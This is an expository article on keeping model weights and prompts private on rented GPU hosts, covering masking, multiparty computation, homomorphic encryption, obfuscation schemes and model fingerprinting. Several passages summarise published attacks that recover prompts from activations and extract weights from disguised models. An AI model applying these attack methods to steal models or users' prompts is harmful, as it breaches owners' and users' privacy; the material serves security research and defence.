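Most of a neural network's computation is multiplying a matrix of weights W by a vector of inputs x. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) outsources this step without revealing x. The customer picks a random vector r and calculates Wr in advance. When the input arrives, the customer sends x + r to the host. The host returns W(x + r) = Wx + Wr, and the customer subtracts Wr, leaving Wx.

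The arithmetic is modulo a prime, so that x + r is equally likely to be anything, whatever x is. Take the prime 101, with

W = [2 1; 1 3], x = (5, 4) and r = (90, 33),

where the semicolon separates the rows of W. The customer calculates Wr = (11, 88) beforehand and sends x + r = (95, 37). The host returns (25, 4). Subtracting (11, 88) modulo 101 gives (14, 17), which is Wx.

In Slalom, the host learns nothing about the input x, but he needs the weights W to do the multiplication. So in their comparison of methods, Tramèr and Boneh list Slalom as giving the model no privacy from the server.

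Each r is safe for only one input, because masking two inputs with the same r would reveal their difference. Calculating Wr also takes as much work as calculating Wx, so the method saves time when a prompt arrives but doesn't reduce the total work. The customer also has to do the steps between the multiplications. In Slalom, a small TEE inside the host's machine takes the customer's role, so messages travel only a short distance. A customer working from home would need about four exchanges for each of the 32 layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. At 30 milliseconds each, that adds almost four seconds per token.

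*Maverick* (2026) applies precomputed masks to language models and, in a data-center setting, generates tokens 10 to 12 times faster than MOSAIC, another recent system. It still needs many rounds of communication, and the paper leaves reducing them to future work.

Masking could protect the private part of the running example if the renter trained it with LoRA. He would give the host only the public matrix W and keep the adapter at home. After subtracting Wr, he would add the adapter's contribution. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this takes 131,072 multiplications instead of 16.8 million. The host would see only random-looking vectors and learn nothing about the prompts or the adapter. However, the renter would have to prepare Wr for every matrix and every token, so he would need a machine that could run the base model anyway.

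### Sharing the weights between hosts

The renter could mask W as well, but *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that this would make outsourcing the multiplication pointless. The renter would give the host W + R, where R is a matrix of random numbers, and subtract Rx from the answer. R is as large as W, so calculating Rx takes as long as calculating Wx.

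A second host could calculate that part. Suppose R = [60 17; 88 5]. Host A gets W + R = [62 18; 89 8], host B gets R, and both get the masked input (95, 37). Modulo 101, A returns (92, 65) and B returns (67, 61). The difference is (25, 4), the same answer as before. Each host has seen only random numbers, but if they share their matrices, they can subtract R from W + R and recover W.

This is the basic idea of secure multiparty computation (MPC), in which several parties compute a result from pieces, called shares, that reveal nothing on their own. Full MPC also keeps the intermediate results in shares, so the renter doesn't have to take part in every layer.

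The cost comes from multiplying two secret numbers, u and v. In a common method, the parties receive shares of random numbers a, b and c = ab in advance. They reveal u − a and v − b to each other, which look random, and use

uv = c + (u − a)b + (v − b)a + (u − a)(v − b).

Each party can work out its share of the right-hand side only after the parties exchange messages. A matrix multiplication needs only one such exchange, because the messages for all its products can be sent together. Nonlinear functions such as softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions, need long chains of multiplications and comparisons in which each step depends on the previous one. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which nonlinear functions accounted for 75% to 90% of total latency.

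### Computing on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) needs only one host. Anyone can combine encryptions of u and v into an encryption of u + v or uv without the key. The customer sends an encrypted prompt, the host runs the whole model on it, and the customer decrypts the result.

Encrypting weights under FHE makes them much larger. *Cachemir* (2026), a system for generating text under FHE, packs up to 32,768 numbers into one encrypted message, built from polynomials with 65,536 coefficients of up to 1,763 bits. A message usually consists of two polynomials, so it takes up to about 29 MB, or 880 bytes per number when fully packed. At that size, a renter's 16 GB file of 8 billion weights would grow to about 7 TB.

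Every multiplication also uses up some of those 1,763 bits. When too few remain, the host has to refresh the message through a slow procedure called bootstrapping. Because FHE of this kind offers only addition and multiplication, the host also has to replace softmax and similar functions with polynomials. A wider range of possible inputs requires a polynomial of higher degree, which means more multiplications and more bootstrapping. The range is especially wide in language models because a few of their internal values are far larger than the rest.

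Systems that use fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) to compute on encrypted data usually encrypt only the prompt. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, Themis. The server holds the weights in plaintext, and the security analysis treats them as public. Most multiplications then take less computation, because only one of the two numbers is encrypted. Themis took just over six minutes to process 128 tokens on an H100.

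### How slow these methods are

*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems and collects the overheads of four that ran models with 7 to 13 billion parameters: NEXUS, which uses fully homomorphic encryption; BumbleBee, which combines homomorphic encryption with secure multi-party computation (MPC); and PUMA and SIGMA, which use MPC. The table also includes Themis.

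| System | Model size | Time | Data exchanged | Who can read the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis (2026) | 8 billion | 366 s for a 128-token input | Encrypted input and result | The server |
| NEXUS (2025) | 8 billion | 52 s per token in batches of 32; about 28 min for one query | Encrypted input and result | The server |
| BumbleBee (2025) | 7 billion | 832 s per token | 5.6 GB per token | The server |
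| PUMA (2023) | 7 billion | 164 s per token | 2.1 GB per token | No single server |
| SIGMA (2024) | 7 to 13 billion | 23 to 38 s per pass, without preparation | 12 to 19 GB, plus 255 to 419 GB of keys | The party that supplies the model |

These figures give a rough sense of scale but don't amount to a ranking. Das and colleagues found that only one of 1,891 possible pairs of systems was directly comparable, because the tests differed in hardware, networks, security assumptions and what they included in the measured time.

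Many of the systems protect both prompts and weights, but usually by hiding the weights from the *customer*. PUMA suits a renter better because it splits both into shares held by three servers, and two of them would have to collude to read anything. At 164 seconds per token, though, it would take about nine hours to produce a 200-token answer that an unprotected RTX 4090 could produce in a few seconds.

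Even that figure is for a 20 Gbit/s local network. Machines on the same local network probably have the same owner, who could combine the shares. Separate owners in different cities would be less likely to do so, but each exchange of messages between their machines would take much longer.

SIGMA is quicker because a trusted dealer prepares keys for the nonlinear steps beforehand. A renter could act as the dealer and give masked weights to each of two hosts, but would have to supply at least 255 GB of fresh keys for each pass through the model. Sending 255 GB takes 34 minutes at 1 Gbit/s.

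The largest model in any conventional system of this kind has stayed at 13 billion parameters since 2024. Das and colleagues project that a 70-billion-parameter model would take between two minutes and several hours per token. Most of the 62 systems also assume that every party follows the protocol and only tries to learn what it can from the messages, but an anonymous host might not follow the protocol.

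### Reordered and rotated weights

A much faster approach disguises the weights in a way that doesn't change the calculation. With the same W and x as before, the renter can swap the columns of W and the entries of x:

[1 2; 3 1] × (4, 5) = (14, 17).

The host gets the right answer without knowing the original order. A rotation mixes the columns instead of reordering them. Rotating the same W and x by about 53 degrees turns them into [2 −1; 3 1] and (6.2, −1.6), and their product is still (14, 17). The GPU runs at nearly full speed with either method.

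Designers of such schemes have relied on there being too many possible disguises to guess. A vector of 4,096 numbers can be ordered in more than 2⁴³²⁵⁰ ways. *PermLLM* (2024) argues that the chance of guessing the right order is negligible, but acknowledges that its security isn't provable.

Reordering a vector leaves its values unchanged, so an attacker can sort two vectors and compare them without knowing either order. *Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) uses this to recover prompts. The attacker can run the model and sees its internal values after some layer, in scrambled order. He tries possible first tokens, runs the model up to that layer for each, sorts the results and keeps the token with the closest match. He then repeats this for each later token. With a vocabulary of V tokens and a prompt of N tokens, this takes at most about V × N trials instead of Vᴺ. Starting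 with the tokens that the same model rates as most likely to come next cuts the average to around 100 trials per token.

*An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives detailed results for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, tested on 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens with values from six different layers. Although PermLLM scrambles both the order of the tokens and the values within each one, the attack recovered 99.0% to 99.9% of prompts perfectly from Gemma and 97.6% to 98.9% from Llama, depending on the layer. Recovering a 50-token prompt typically took about two minutes.

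The attack also applies to two other schemes, STIP and Centaur. STIP is the closest to what a renter needs, since it gives the server reordered weights and withholds the table that turns tokens into vectors. But many models reuse that table in their final layer, where the host can find it. The host then has a working copy of the model, even without restoring the original order.

For a fine-tuned public model, the host could probably undo the disguise. Each disguised column will closely resemble one column of the public base, so he can match them up. A rotation that affects only one side of the matrix isn't much better, because a standard formula gives the rotation that best turns one known matrix into another.

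Shuffling a model's internal values has also failed to protect weights from customers. In some fast MPC designs, the customer calculates the nonlinear steps on the shuffled values. Li and colleagues sent nearly identical queries, matched up the values that had barely changed, and solved for the weights. They extracted close copies of the weights of two small models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2, for about $1 in query fees.

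### An ordinary GPU with a small TEE

Some designs trust the CPU but not the GPU. A TEE on the CPU holds the secrets and computes the nonlinear steps, while an ordinary GPU multiplies disguised weights. This could in principle suit a gaming card in a server with Intel TDX, though the physical attacks on the CPU would still work.

The TEE has to remove the disguise much faster than it could do the multiplication itself, so designers use simple disguises. ArrowCloak, published in 2025, replaces each column wᵢ of the weights with

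pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv,

where pᵢ and qᵢ are secret numbers and v is one secret vector for the whole matrix. It then shuffles the columns. The TEE needs to multiply the input by v only once to correct every column.

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) exploited that shortcut in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*. They found the direction that all the disguised columns shared, removed it, and matched what remained to the public base model. They needed only the base model and the disguised weights, without any queries or private data. Across six combinations of model and task, they matched at least 99.92% of columns correctly. Their copies of three classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94.4% to 99.5% of test inputs.

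Liu and colleagues found that ArrowCloak's designers had only rewritten their scheme to look like Learning with Errors, a well-studied problem in cryptography, and had not proved their claim that breaking the scheme was as hard as solving that problem. A proof would have to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors.

Using more secret vectors helps but requires more computation. With 512 of them on BERT-base, a small language model, the copy agreed with the original only 48% of the time, about chance level for that two-way task. Correcting the output of a 768 by 768 matrix would then take about 786,000 multiplications per input vector, more than the 590,000 needed to do the whole multiplication inside the TEE.

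Zhou and colleagues broke a wider family of these schemes, including TSQP and LoRO, by combining several disguised versions of the same weights with a little task data. Changing the disguise regularly, which designers had intended as a defence, gives the attacker more versions to compare. Their replacement scheme withstood this attack, but they haven't tested it against one designed for it and don't claim it is secure in general. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes a related failure in a system that built its masks from a fixed set of noise vectors. An attacker could learn the set and then recover all the weights, layer by layer.

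These attacks mostly rely on a related model being public. A model trained entirely in private would be harder to recover, but few people who rent single gaming GPUs have one.

### Splitting a model across hosts

The renter could also give layers 1 to 16 to one host and layers 17 to 32 to another. Each host runs its part at full speed and passes the results on, and neither has the whole model.

Splitting the weights among several hosts protects them only if the hosts don't collude. If each of four independent hosts has a 2% chance of stealing its part, the chance that all four do is 0.02⁴, or about 1 in 6 million. If one person owns all four machines under different names, the chance is 2%. On a marketplace that hides the owners' identities, a renter can't tell these cases apart.

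Half a fine-tuned model may also be worth stealing, because a host could fill in the missing layers from the public base model and would probably get some of the benefit of the fine-tuning.

Prompts are even less safe. The values that one host passes to the next, called activations, contain enough information to reconstruct the text. Thomas and colleagues recovered at least 99.7% of prompts perfectly from unscrambled activations, even at layer 26. Their attacker knew the earlier layers' weights, but a host with only part of a fine-tuned model would have to approximate them with the public base model. Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, tested three attacks on split models. Two exceeded 90% accuracy, and the third, under stricter conditions, was typically above 50%.

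*Hidden No More* also proposes a defence, Cascade, which divides a prompt's tokens, rather than the model's layers, among several parties. It is meant for models with public weights, so it wouldn't keep a private model secret.

In training, the gradients used to adjust the weights can reveal data too. For a layer that calculates Wx, the gradient from one example is the product of an error vector g and the input x. If g = (2, −1) and x = (5, 4), the gradient is [10 8; −5 −4]. Both rows are multiples of (5, 4), so anyone who sees the gradient can recover x up to a scale factor. Averaging over many examples mixes their inputs, which makes recovering them harder but doesn't reliably prevent it.

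#### Models that participants can't extract

*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) proposed that strangers could train a model together and share the income from it, provided that none of them could obtain the full set of weights. Splitting the weights among participants isn't enough to prevent this, because a participant can leave, rejoin under another name and collect the parts one at a time.

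*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) makes parts of a model incompatible if they are copied at different times. At regular intervals, neighbouring hosts agree on a random invertible matrix T. One host multiplies its outgoing weights by T, and the other multiplies its incoming weights by T⁻¹. The two cancel, so the model works as before, but a part copied from one host before the change no longer fits a part copied from the other after it. With a change every 30 seconds, this added 3% to response time and 10% to GPU memory use. After 10,000 changes, two small models still performed as well as before.

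A thief could join mismatched parts and retrain the result. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, this took at least 60% of the computing needed to train a model of the same quality from scratch. That is a serious deterrent, but it falls short of the standard in *Protocol Learning*, which requires extraction to take more computing than training from scratch.

The protection also depends on the number of parts. Long and colleagues estimate the chance of extraction as roughly

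(T − 2)(3pR)ˢ,

where T is now the number of time steps, p the attacker's share of all machines, R the number of copies of each part and S the number of parts. With one copy of each part and an attacker who controls 1% of the machines, a month of 30-second steps gives a chance of about 7% for four parts and less than one in ten million for eight.

All this assumes that most participants are honest and that no group holds every part at once. Long and colleagues simulated the system on one machine and haven't tested it among real strangers. If the model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, a host could probably also work out T by comparing their part with the public base. The method therefore seems better suited to models that are private from the start.

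### Reducing what there is to steal

Keeping secrets off the machine is more practical for most renters. It prevents the host from copying whatever the renter leaves out, but doesn't protect anything the renter uploads.

The renter can often put the necessary facts in the prompt instead of fine-tuning a public model, but then he has to protect the prompts. He can also replace names, addresses and record numbers in training data and prompts with codes, and keep the list of codes off the rented machine. A model trained on such data can't leak the names. De-identification is imperfect, however, because a rare disease combined with an age and a postcode may still identify one person.

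Short-lived credentials protect the renter's other accounts. The renter can issue a key that reads a single file and expires after ten minutes, by which time the instance has downloaded the file. The host can use the key during those ten minutes but not afterward, and the downloaded file remains on his disk.

Canary tokens, the bait described earlier, can only reveal copying after it has happened. Besides fake cloud keys, a renter can plant a record for an invented patient, with an email address the renter controls. If a message arrives at that address, somebody has used the records.

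A model fingerprint does the same for weights. Before uploading the model, the renter trains it to give odd answers to a few secret questions, with different questions for each host. If he later suspects that an online service is running his model, he asks it those questions. If an unrelated model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving each odd answer, and the questions were independent, it would have a one in a billion chance of matching three by coincidence. The thief may weaken the fingerprint by training the model further, and the renter can't test a copy that the thief only uses privately.
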